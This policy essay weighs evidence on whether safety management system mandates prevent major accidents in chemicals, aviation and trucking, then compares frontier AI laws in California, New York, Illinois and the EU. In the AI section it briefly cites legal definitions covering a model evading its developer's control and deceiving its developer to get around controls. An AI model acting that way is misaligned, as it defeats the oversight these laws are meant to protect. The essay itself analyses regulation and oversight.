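The case against fines is stronger. Suppose the resin plant puts off a new relief system that costs $5 million. At 6% interest, each year of delay saves it $300,000. If an inspector comes once in ten years, always notices the delay, and proves one wilful violation at the maximum, the fine averages about $16,550 a year. JD Supra reported in early 2022 on a bill to raise the maximum to $700,000, but even that would average only $70,000 a year, and the 2026 figures show that Congress did not enact it. At the current maximum, OSHA would need about 18 wilful citations per inspection to cancel the saving. It issued hundreds at Texas City.

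This calculation leaves out the main reason to buy the relief system, which is that an explosion could cost the company far more than any fine. A firm that sees that risk clearly needs little pressure from OSHA. Fines matter most for firms that underestimate the risk, but those firms may also underestimate their chance of a wilful citation.

The failure-to-abate penalty discourages the plant from delaying repairs better than a larger one-off fine would. At the maximum rate, 30 days of penalties come to $496,500 for each uncorrected fault, more than the plant saves in a year by waiting. But the plant pays only if OSHA reinspects, and the daily charge generally stops after 30 days, so a fault left for a year costs no more in penalties than one left for a month.

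## Whether the mandates reduce major accidents

Fines and closures can push a firm to run its safety management system (SMS), but those penalties are worth imposing only if an SMS prevents accidents. Researchers have found reasonable evidence that firms with an SMS have fewer everyday injuries. The evidence on major accidents is much weaker, partly because few researchers have studied them and partly because they are so rare that even a useful reduction is hard to detect.

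### Two reviews of the research

Matthew Thomas's 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) covered research from any industry. He searched seven databases for peer-reviewed articles in English since 1980 and found 2,009. Only 37 met his criteria, which were that a study evaluate whether an SMS or some part of it works and that it measure safety numerically.

| | Everyday injuries | Major accidents | Total |
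|---|---|---|---|
| Objective measures, such as accident rates | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Self-reports only | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 23 | 14 | 37 |

Only four studies used objective measures in industries where the SMS is meant to prevent major accidents. The other ten relied on what people in those industries reported about safety. Such surveys often ask the same person to rate both the SMS and its results. A manager who thinks well of the company will probably rate both highly, so the scores will be correlated even if the SMS does nothing.

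Thomas also graded the studies' designs on a scale from medical research. Seventeen compared groups over the same period, while 16 measured outcomes only after the arrangements were in place. One was a randomised trial, by LaMontagne and colleagues in 2004, which would normally be the best evidence, but it did not measure whether safety improved.

In 2007, Robson and colleagues reviewed research on occupational safety systems. They started with more than 4,000 papers and kept 13, of which three had comparison groups and one was a randomised trial. Thomas gave their review his top grade, which is meant for reviews of randomised trials, so the grade overstates the strength of the evidence.

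Thomas wrote in his summary for industry that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries", but in his discussion he wrote that even the most recent research could not adequately answer the question. The discussion is closer to what he found about major accidents.

### Fewer injuries, but no agreed reason

Most of the 15 objective studies of everyday harm, which were mainly in manufacturing, construction and chemicals, found significant benefits from parts of a safety management system (SMS). In two of them, companies with a certified SMS had significantly lower accident rates than companies without one.

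The researchers disagreed about which parts of a safety management system matter. On Thai building sites, incident investigation, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives were associated with lower accident rates. In American manufacturing, the most important parts were hazard identification, tracking of hazard-control work, and health promotion. A Spanish team singled out quality management tools and more power for workers, and a Dutch team emphasised constructive talks between the shop floor and line managers. An Australian study of road maintenance found no link between workers' views of safety management and how safely they behaved.

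Thomas suggested that effort across the whole system may matter more than any single part, which would explain the scattered findings. A simpler explanation is that a well-run company does many things well, and each research team may have found whichever good habits it asked about. If so, making a badly run company adopt one of those habits might achieve little.

### The few studies of major hazards

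In 2008, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues tested whether companies with few injuries also have few major accidents, which would make the injury studies relevant here. They linked American companies' injury records to data from the risk management plans that plants file with the EPA. According to the ATSB review, they found no real relationship between everyday safety and rare, severe events. Evidence that an SMS reduces cut hands and falls therefore doesn't show that it prevents explosions.

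In 1996, Hurst and colleagues used a standard audit to score safety management at hazardous sites in Europe and found that the scores predicted neither lost-time injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. Leaks are much more common than explosions, so rarity is a less convincing explanation for this result. The audit may have measured management poorly, or good scores may have reflected good documents rather than good management.

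A more encouraging 2003 study of British offshore oil and gas linked management commitment and health promotion to lower accident rates. But Thomas's account of the study does not separate injuries from major accidents, and health promotion is unlikely to prevent a blowout.

In 2006 Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott reported that accidents had fallen less than expected after process safety rules came in. They wrote that most practitioners still believed an "effective" management system was the key to reducing accidents, but thought the rules had not led industry to adopt such systems.

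The practitioners may be right, since OSHA found that refineries had extensive documents but implemented them badly. However, if a system counts as effective only when no accident follows, no accident record could count against their belief. A fair test would rate the systems before any accidents happen, as Hurst and colleagues did.

### What the European accident database can show

The Seveso directives have covered thousands of sites for decades, and member states report major accidents to a shared database. In its 2025 report, the European Commission called these data evidence that Seveso III "significantly contributes to achieving a low frequency of major accidents". It reported an average of fewer than 30 major accidents a year in the EU between 2005 and 2022, and 22 a year between 2019 and 2022.

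The figure of 22 major accidents a year appears to be too high. The database has 87 entries for those four years, or about 22 a year, but 24 of them are near misses and one is an "other" event. The remaining 62 met the criteria for a major accident. That is about 16 a year, or one for every 710 covered sites.

The annual counts of major accidents from 2019 to 2022 were 16, 16, 24 and 6. The drop in 2022 is probably due largely to slow reporting. The Commission notes that reports can take six months to two years to appear and that accidents still under investigation are missing. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because the Commission gives 40 in its text but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24.

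Even if the reported fall in accidents is accurate, it would take a comparison to show that the Seveso directive caused it. The United Kingdom had about 8% of all Seveso sites in 2018, so its departure from the EU would by itself have reduced the total. Equipment may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the directive. The Commission gives no figures for similar sites outside the directive, and comparing against those would be the natural way to separate its effect from other causes.

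Comparing sites within the directive doesn't show whether stricter duties reduce accidents. Upper-tier sites, which have the strictest duties, make up less than half of all sites but had most of the published accidents. They also hold more of the dangerous substances, so their larger share of accidents doesn't show that the duties cause them. Comparisons that favour the directive need the same caution.

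### Ships, airlines and trucks

The international safety management code for shipping took effect in 1998. In Australia it applies to all passenger ships and to cargo ships with a tonnage of 500 or more. Because the code is international, shipowners cannot easily avoid it by sailing elsewhere, but researchers also have few large ships outside the code for comparison.

Thomas included two maritime studies. One of them, Lu and Tsai (2010), found that workers' self-reported behaviour depended more on safety policy and on how they saw their supervisors than on other parts of the SMS. Lu and Tsai recommended that shipping companies invest large sums in rules, procedures and training. Their survey doesn't fully support that advice, because it doesn't show that the companies would lose fewer ships.

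For airlines, American officials have made stronger claims. When it proposed extending Part 5, the FAA (2023) said the SMS approach had "helped create the safest era in aviation history". When the final rule came out, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, called its requirements "proven strategies" (NTSB, 2024).

According to the FAA, commercial aviation accidents have fallen over several decades. Its voluntary SMS programme began in 2007, and airlines were not required to have an SMS until 2018. These systems may have helped to continue the decline, but they cannot explain the earlier part of it.

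*Summary of an evidence-based safety management system for heavy vehicle transport operations* examines what safer trucking companies do, using insurance claims for truck damage as a stand-in for crashes. Mooren surveyed managers at Australian companies with low and high claim rates, then checked the answers by interviewing managers and drivers, reading documents and visiting sites.

The survey found 37 differences between the two groups, and the checks confirmed 27. Sixteen were what earlier research would predict. For example, companies with fewer claims paid drivers for time worked, including waiting time, and set deadlines for answering drivers' safety concerns. The other 11 were the opposite of what that research would predict. Companies with more claims had more policies and accreditations, and did more training and monitoring.

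Mooren took this as a reason to doubt the value of those practices. Companies with many crashes may instead write policies and seek accreditation because of those crashes. She found only associations, so her data fit both explanations. They suggest that a regulator who counted policies and certificates might give higher ratings to the companies with more crashes.

The checks also showed that managers' survey answers were not always reliable. Companies with high claim rates had reported more of some kinds of safety training, but their drivers said the companies did not offer it. Managers at some of these companies admitted that they did not carry out the recruitment checks they had reported.

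### The FAA's case for its 2024 rule

After the charter company Phoenix Air Group said that no known study showed that safety management systems reduce accidents, the FAA acknowledged that it had no studies of accident rates to cite for its 2024 rule. It relied instead on the reasoning that a firm that finds its hazards can control them.

The FAA also cited participants in its voluntary programme. One reported that managers now acted on low-risk safety issues within 90 days and on high-risk ones within hours. Another had seen a substantial drop in the main risks it tracked. These examples suggest that a safety management system can change how a company behaves, but they come from firms that chose to join.

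To estimate the benefits, the FAA reviewed accidents from 2015 to 2019. Charter and commuter operators had 215, with 121 deaths, and air tour operators had 33, with 16 deaths. Focusing on accidents with deaths or serious injuries, the FAA judged that an SMS could have mitigated the risk in 35 of the charter accidents and four of the air tour accidents. It judged that better systems at designers and manufacturers could have mitigated 11 more, for a total of 50.

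The FAA looked at causes in hindsight and asked whether an SMS could have addressed them. It called the probability that an SMS would have done so "uncertain" and did not quantify it.

Regulators usually have more evidence of a rule's likely effect than they have for safety management system mandates. According to *Assessing Risk Effectiveness and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, transport safety rules tend to require engineering solutions, and analysts can estimate how much a device reduces the probability of death or injury. For example, engineers can test how often a terrain warning sounds early enough for a pilot to climb, but there is no equivalent test for a safety policy or a hazard log.

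The FAA lists a 2020 helicopter crash at Calabasas, California, which killed nine people, among the accidents that a safety management system (SMS) might have prevented. But the company already had an SMS, and investigators found that its failure to use and oversee the system had contributed to the accident. A mandate would have prevented the crash only if it had made the company use the system it already had.

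### How many deaths the rule must prevent

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost firms $47.4 million a year. It did not put a total value on the benefits, but the number of prevented deaths that would justify the cost can be calculated from the "value of a statistical life", which American transport regulators use. The FAA's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* defines this as the total people would pay for reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $13.7 million, which was the transport department's figure in 2024, according to The Air Current.

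Dividing $47.4 million by $13.7 million gives 3.5 deaths a year. The costs are in 2022 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would raise the number slightly.

| Firms | Cost a year | Deaths to prevent each year | Deaths a year, 2015–2019 | Share to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and commuter operators | $35.3 million | 2.6 | 24.2 | 11% |
| Air tour operators | $7.1 million | 0.5 | 3.2 | 16% |
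| Manufacturers | $4.9 million | 0.4 | Spread over many kinds of flying | Not calculated |

The target for manufacturers looks easy to meet, because preventing one death every three years would be enough and a design fault in an airliner can kill hundreds. For charter operators, the answer depends on the probability that the FAA left open. Even if the 35 accidents had caused all 121 deaths, an SMS would have to prevent about one in nine of them. If they had caused half, it would have to prevent more than one in five of that half.

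Counting avoided injuries and aircraft damage would lower the number of prevented deaths needed. Counting the cost of fixing the hazards an SMS finds would raise it, but the FAA left that cost out because nobody knows yet what firms will find. Phoenix Air Group's fixes ranged from free to hundreds of thousands of dollars per modified aircraft.

The cost estimates are also uncertain, because they come from a small sample of firms in the voluntary programme. LifeFlight of Maine, an air ambulance operator, said its costs had been about three times the FAA's figure, though it gave no breakdown. If that were typical, the rule would have to prevent nearly a third of all deaths in charter operations for its benefits to cover its costs.

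The case for a mandate is weakest for the smallest firms. The FAA considered excusing charter operators that use only one pilot in command, which would have saved $3 million a year. Only one of the 35 charter accidents involved such an operator. Over five years the savings would total $15 million, a little more than the value assigned to one life, so covering these operators is worth the cost only if an SMS would very probably have prevented that accident and at least one death in it. The FAA later identified another single-pilot accident, from 2020 or 2021, and it excused some single-pilot operators from parts of the rule.

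### Why accident counts can hide a real improvement

Charter operators must have an SMS by 28 May 2027, so in 2032 someone could compare five years with the mandate to an earlier five years without it. The comparison would probably reveal little about the mandate's effect, because accident counts vary by chance. A count of 215 typically differs from its long-run average by about 15, the square root of 215, even if safety has not changed.

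If the mandate reduced accidents by 10%, the count would fall from 215 to about 193, a difference of 21 or 22. The standard error, which is the typical size of a random difference between two such periods, is about 20, so chance alone often produces a change this large. Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously. A 25% fall would be 54 accidents, or nearly 2.8 standard errors, and would probably be detectable.

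A longer record would help, but not enough. According to Business Jet Traveler's *NTSB Probes Top Safety Concerns in Part 135*, the NTSB studied 116 fatal and 460 non-fatal charter accidents over 12 years. The table repeats the calculation for that record and for the major accidents in the EU database, assuming an equally long period after the change.

| What researchers count | Accidents before | 10% fall, in standard errors | 25% fall, in standard errors |
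|---|---|---|---|
| Charter accidents, 5 years | 215 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Charter accidents, 12 years | 576 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Fatal charter accidents, 12 years | 116 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Major accidents at Seveso sites, 4 years | 62 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

With five years of data before the mandate and five after, a standard test would detect a 10% drop in charter operators' accidents less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would require about 1,500 accidents in each period. At the recent rate of 43 accidents a year, that would take 35 years before the mandate and 35 after.

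The FAA's rule pays for itself if it prevents about 11% of charter deaths, but an effect that small would be hard to distinguish from no effect in the accident record. This is a serious problem for the FAA's case. Death counts are even noisier than accident counts, because a single crash can kill nine people.

Accident totals might not show the benefit even if an SMS worked as well as the FAA thought it could. If an SMS had prevented all 35 of the charter accidents that the FAA thought it could have mitigated, the five-year total would have fallen from 215 to 180, a drop of less than two standard errors. Researchers would do better to count only the types of accident that an SMS is likely to affect, but they would have to choose those types in advance. Otherwise they could pick whichever types happened to fall.

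For the same reason, a study that finds no effect is weak evidence against the mandates. Thomas makes this point about the lack of a demonstrated link between SMSs and major accidents, which may reflect the difficulty of measurement more than the absence of a relationship. The Commission's low numbers and the critics' lack of proof are both consistent with a moderate benefit or none.

### Good firms first, and rules after disasters

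More data wouldn't isolate the effect of certification if certified and uncertified firms differed in other ways. Suppose an industry has 100 careful firms, each with a 1% chance of an accident in a year, and 100 careless firms, each with a 3% chance. Eighty of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones get a certified SMS. The certified firms would average a total of 1.4 accidents a year and the uncertified firms 2.6. Certified firms would have 46% fewer accidents even if certification had no effect.

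Companies that volunteer for an extra safety standard were probably safer than average before they joined, which could explain some of the results for certified companies in the injury studies. The consultancy Aviation Safety Solutions told the FAA that operators at stage 3 of a voluntary standard for business aviation had not had a fatal accident in 20 years. The FAA replied that it lacked the data to confirm the rate. Even if the claim is correct, the operators' safety before they joined could help explain it.

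A mandate partly avoids this selection problem because careless firms must comply too. But the firms it adds are the least likely to run the system well, so the benefits that volunteers get may overstate what the average firm will gain.

Before-and-after comparisons are biased because governments usually write rules after a run of disasters. If an industry averages four major accidents a year, has eight in one bad year, and has four again the year after a new law, the law will seem to have halved accidents even if the industry has only returned to its average. OSHA and the European Community both wrote their chemical rules in response to well-known accidents, so a comparison that starts in the worst years will favour the rules.

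The attention that comes with a new system may also matter. *SMS Under the Microscope* (Darby, 2013) compares it with the experiments at the Hawthorne factory near Chicago, where output seemed to rise whichever way researchers changed the lighting, perhaps because workers knew they were being watched. If an SMS works mainly because everyone is thinking about it, its benefits may fade once the manuals are finished and the inspectors have gone.

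### Whether regulators should wait for proof

Thomas argues that logic is enough to justify some parts of an SMS, using the familiar joke that no researcher would test parachutes by making a control group jump without them. For example, a company has to investigate an accident to find out what caused it and prevent it from happening again.

Comparing the mandates to parachutes overstates the case for them, though. Parachutes need no trial because their effect is so large and immediate, whereas the effect of a safety policy can't be observed directly. The argument also supports investigating accidents well, but a rule can only guarantee that a firm investigates. A reluctant firm may blame the operator on shift and end the investigation there.

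Thomas describes how a mandate might do harm. Firms limit what they spend on safety, but the list of SMS components keeps growing because few managers would dare to drop one. Each new component may take time and money from the ones that matter, and without good evidence about which those are, a regulator can't tell whether an addition helps. Thomas still concludes that an SMS is an important tool and that lack of proof is no reason to abandon precautions. That seems right for hazards this severe, but it supports keeping a modest mandate more than continually adding to one.

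### Studies that could do better

Darby doubts that any flight department would agree to use an SMS in only half of its operations. A regulator could avoid this problem by randomising between firms. The FAA could have drawn lots to decide which charter operators had to comply in 2025 and which in 2027, and compared the two groups in between. Trade groups had asked for staggered deadlines, but the FAA set a single deadline for all charter operators, so researchers will not have this comparison.

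Assigning compliance deadlines at random would keep better firms from skewing the comparison, but there would still be too few accidents to detect a moderate effect. Suppose half the industry had to comply two years before the other half. Without any effect from the rule, each half would have about 43 accidents in those two years. A 25% reduction in the half that complied first would be a difference of about 11 accidents, which is only 1.2 standard errors and too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

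The trial would therefore have to measure something more common, such as flights that come too close to the ground or overdue safety repairs. Chemical regulators could count leaks. Choosing events that precede major accidents is difficult, and the American comparison of injuries with chemical accidents shows that a plausible choice can be wrong.

Researchers can also study the mandates without a trial by comparing plants or ships just above a regulatory threshold with those just below it, which should be similar in other respects. OSHA's rule applies to a process with 10,000 pounds of flammable gas but not to one with 9,000, and the shipping code has a cut-off at 500 gross tonnage. Comparing only accidents per plant would miss any benefit from firms that keep less on site to stay below OSHA's threshold.

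In 2025 the ATSB began another study, *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, which covers air transport operators. The bureau says that SMSs are widely credited with improving safety, but that several of its recent investigations found significant problems in how operators set them up and used them. It wants to document the common deficiencies and how parts of the systems depend on one another. It had not published a final report by June 2026. The results may help explain why some systems fail, as the one at Calabasas did, but because the study is about deficiencies, it will not count the accidents that working systems prevent.

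## What AI laws already ask of developers' safety management

Lawmakers have started to regulate frontier AI developers without waiting for better evidence that a safety management system (SMS) prevents major accidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although the main duties in Illinois's law don't apply until 2028. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies.

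| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm writes | A framework, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, and it must commission a yearly audit report | Under the code of practice, a framework and a report on each model |
| Who receives it | The public; the state's emergency office gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The public; a new office in the financial regulator gets the same | The public; the emergency agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted audit | The Commission's AI Office |
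| Who checks it | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An auditor the firm hires | The AI Office |
| What staff may report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches, if they work on safety | No provision in the act | As in California | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

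### A framework the firm writes for itself

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts its main duty on large frontier developers, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework (the statute calls it a frontier AI framework). Large frontier developers are companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later rounds of training count towards the computing total, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first and another 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning is over the threshold.

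The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only three kinds of incident count:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight;
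- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including the capabilities that trigger safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the company uses only internally. Unlike OSHA's rule on hazard analysis, the law sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could probably cover outside assessment by promising to consult experts where it sees fit, and would then have to do only that.

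SB 53 requires a working system, because a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it is in breach, but the developer decides how extensive that system is. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list of requirements, but it requires a description "in detail", which would make a one-sentence answer harder to defend.

Smaller developers that cross the computing threshold need only report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Unlike the tiers in Seveso III, the revenue threshold for further duties does not depend on the hazard, so a start-up with a very capable model and few customers is not required to have a framework. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged that these companies'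 models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation might then be needed.

### What reaches a regulator

California developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to send them to an agency. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for incident reports. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services may consider a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

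New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement, which lists the company, its offices, main owners and contacts but contains nothing about safety. Neither state approves a framework or a model before release.

The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief had copied a dangerous model's weights but not yet used them, the developer would apparently have nothing to report. A chemical plant would have to investigate a comparable near miss. The state laws do cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

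### Illinois requires audits and California regulates auditors

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the only American state with this requirement, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (formerly SB 315) requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

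The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees this as a shift from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes operate as intended. That would move the evidence from "present" to "operating" on the scale that aviation regulators use. The audit mostly doesn't show whether the safeguards are "suitable", because the auditor checks compliance with the act and the act lets the developer choose its own safeguards.

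The result is weaker still because the developer picks and pays the auditor, as firms usually do with outside auditors. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the state gets only a redacted copy of the report, even on request. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from that copy. OSHA's inspectors, by contrast, can read a refinery's commercially secret process data on site.

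The audit was the most disputed part of the bill. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added the competence rules. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Representative Daniel Didech argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. Accounting firms know how to test internal controls, but that experience doesn't equip them to judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good.

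California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must consider their technical staff, independence and conflicts of interest, and must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. But under a clause in the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, no developer has to hire one of these organizations.

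A developer might still want an audit, because one that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register.

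Illinois will require audits before there is an agreed standard for judging frontier safety, while California will work on standards without requiring audits. AI has no finished equivalent of the engineering codes that OSHA relies on, so the Illinois statute can refer only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers cannot meet these duties just by publishing a policy, because they must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

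The code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market. They don't have to wait for approval. But because the office can judge a company's measures against the act's own duties, a developer gains less by writing a weak framework than it would in California.

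The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, the closest equivalent in AI law to Article 19 of Seveso III.

### What staff may report

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. In Illinois, they may also report to the state's emergency agency. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share reports with directors every quarter, except with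 any director a report accuses. California's SB 53 requires the same channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois addition.

In California, a safety employee who is punished for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. New York's act has no section on staff reports, so employees there must rely on other laws.

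A vague framework also narrows what staff can safely report. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to a test for biological weapons knowledge before every release, and a manager skips it. A safety employee can report that as a breach. Without that commitment, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the release creates a substantial danger, which is harder to show when nobody has run the test.

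The state AI laws protect reports much as aviation rules do, but aviation firms must accept reports of ordinary hazards as well as catastrophic ones. The state laws also give workers no role in risk assessments and no right to stop a release. California's refinery workers, by contrast, can recommend shutting down a unit. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role must rely on general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, is broader and also covers contractors.

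### Fines and the power to stop

In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaking a framework, and none of the acts lets an agency halt training or withdraw a model. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $3 million, the amount of the penalty, in about 79 minutes, and could face an EU fine of up to $600 million.

New York and Illinois ban large developers from developing or operating a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the state's costs. The specified penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a company that ignored this licence-like requirement for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share.

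The Illinois General Assembly made it a separate violation not to have an audit, but an unfavourable audit carries no automatic penalty. The Attorney General would have to prove in court that the developer broke its framework, possibly using a report from which the developer had removed the most useful details.

### Who would inspect

None of the three state laws provides for routine visits to a developer's offices. The officials who receive the documents work in emergency management or financial regulation. None of the acts sets qualifications for these officials, though Illinois does set requirements for the private auditors whose reports its officials read.

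The workload should be manageable because the laws cover so few companies. If they covered ten and a state hired 20 specialists, there would be two officials per company, a far better ratio than OSHA has for chemical plants. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost. Recruiting will be harder because the developers would like to hire the same people.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the law behind California's auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. At $250,000 a post, that would pay for 20 to 40 people to oversee auditors rather than developers.

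Much of governments' technical skill is in bodies that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies depend largely on developers' cooperation. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Such access helps officials judge a model, but it wouldn't show them whether managers had overruled the safety team. The EU's AI Office can examine both, since it can demand a company's documents as well as test its models.

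### When the firm rewrites its promises

Anthropic's scaling policy shows the limits of holding a company to its own rules. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

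Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the less careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This has some force, because a paused AI developer may lose customers, researchers and influence to rivals with weaker safeguards, whereas closing a badly run chemical plant does not make the reactor at the next plant more dangerous. But every competitor can make the same argument, so it would excuse all of them from pausing. It better supports a rule that binds all developers than leaving each to decide.

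The revision removed a fixed standard that outsiders could use to judge Anthropic's decisions. Going ahead without the promised safeguards would have broken a commitment before February, but afterwards it could comply with the policy.

State law would not have prevented a change like this. SB 53 lets developers rewrite the framework it requires them to publish, which may be a different document from their scaling policy. If they make a material change, they must publish it with a justification within 30 days. Suppose the imaginary developer's framework bars release of any model that fails the biological weapons test, and a model fails on 1 March. The developer could delete the rule on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the new framework by the end of the month.

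The developer would still have to publish a summary of the test result with the model. It might also break the ban on misleading statements if it left the old framework online in the meantime. But the release would no longer violate the framework, and an Illinois auditor could find that the developer had complied.

A chemical plant can rewrite its procedures, but it must still comply with OSHA's fourteen elements. Seveso III also requires operators of upper-tier sites to notify the authority before making significant changes. States could similarly require developers to give 30 days' notice before weakening a safeguard, so that officials and staff would have time to object while the company still chose which safeguards to use.

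### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls. It includes an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company that neglected its controls would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

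The voluntary accord probably can't replace the Illinois audits either, because it requires nothing. Federal rules can replace the Illinois law only if they require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to meeting that condition. It would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper.

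### The arguments over a stronger mandate

Supporters of stronger rules doubt that companies' own promises will be enough. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, said California must take the lead on assessing AI's safety risks because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so, according to his office. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, backed SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary measures in a letter (Omidyar Network, 2026). Neither law forces a developer to do anything, but the affirmative safety proposal by Wasil and colleagues would go much further.

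Critics object to the burden and to the lack of settled standards. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois senators that the audit would force private companies to make highly subjective judgements. Her objection is fair while auditors lack a benchmark for safeguards, but the Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company did what it promised, which is easier to settle. Kudon, another critic quoted by WTTW News, complained that Illinois had abandoned the idea of three states following the same framework in the first year of such laws. OpenAI has endorsed the common state model as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

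The danger of standardising too early is most serious for technical tests. A law that named today's biological weapons test could oblige developers to keep running it after it was no longer adequate for newer models. Coglianese and Crum prefer management rules for this reason. A duty to study hazards, record who accepted each risk and give notice before weakening a safeguard would not tie developers to any particular test. Complying would still cost money, and developers might produce paperwork just to satisfy auditors.

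Others fear that regulation protects established companies. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of rival laboratories of lobbying for rules that would let them capture the industry. The revenue threshold in the state laws partly addresses this concern, because start-ups are exempt from the framework and audit duties until their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A stricter mandate with the same threshold would apply mainly to established companies, but it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

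## The fourteen process safety elements applied to a frontier AI developer

American state laws let a frontier AI developer decide how strict its safety framework will be. OSHA's process safety management (PSM) rule gives a chemical plant less choice, because it requires the same fourteen elements at every plant it covers. Most of these elements would also make sense at a company that trains AI models, but the company and its inspectors would have to work out new contents for some of them.

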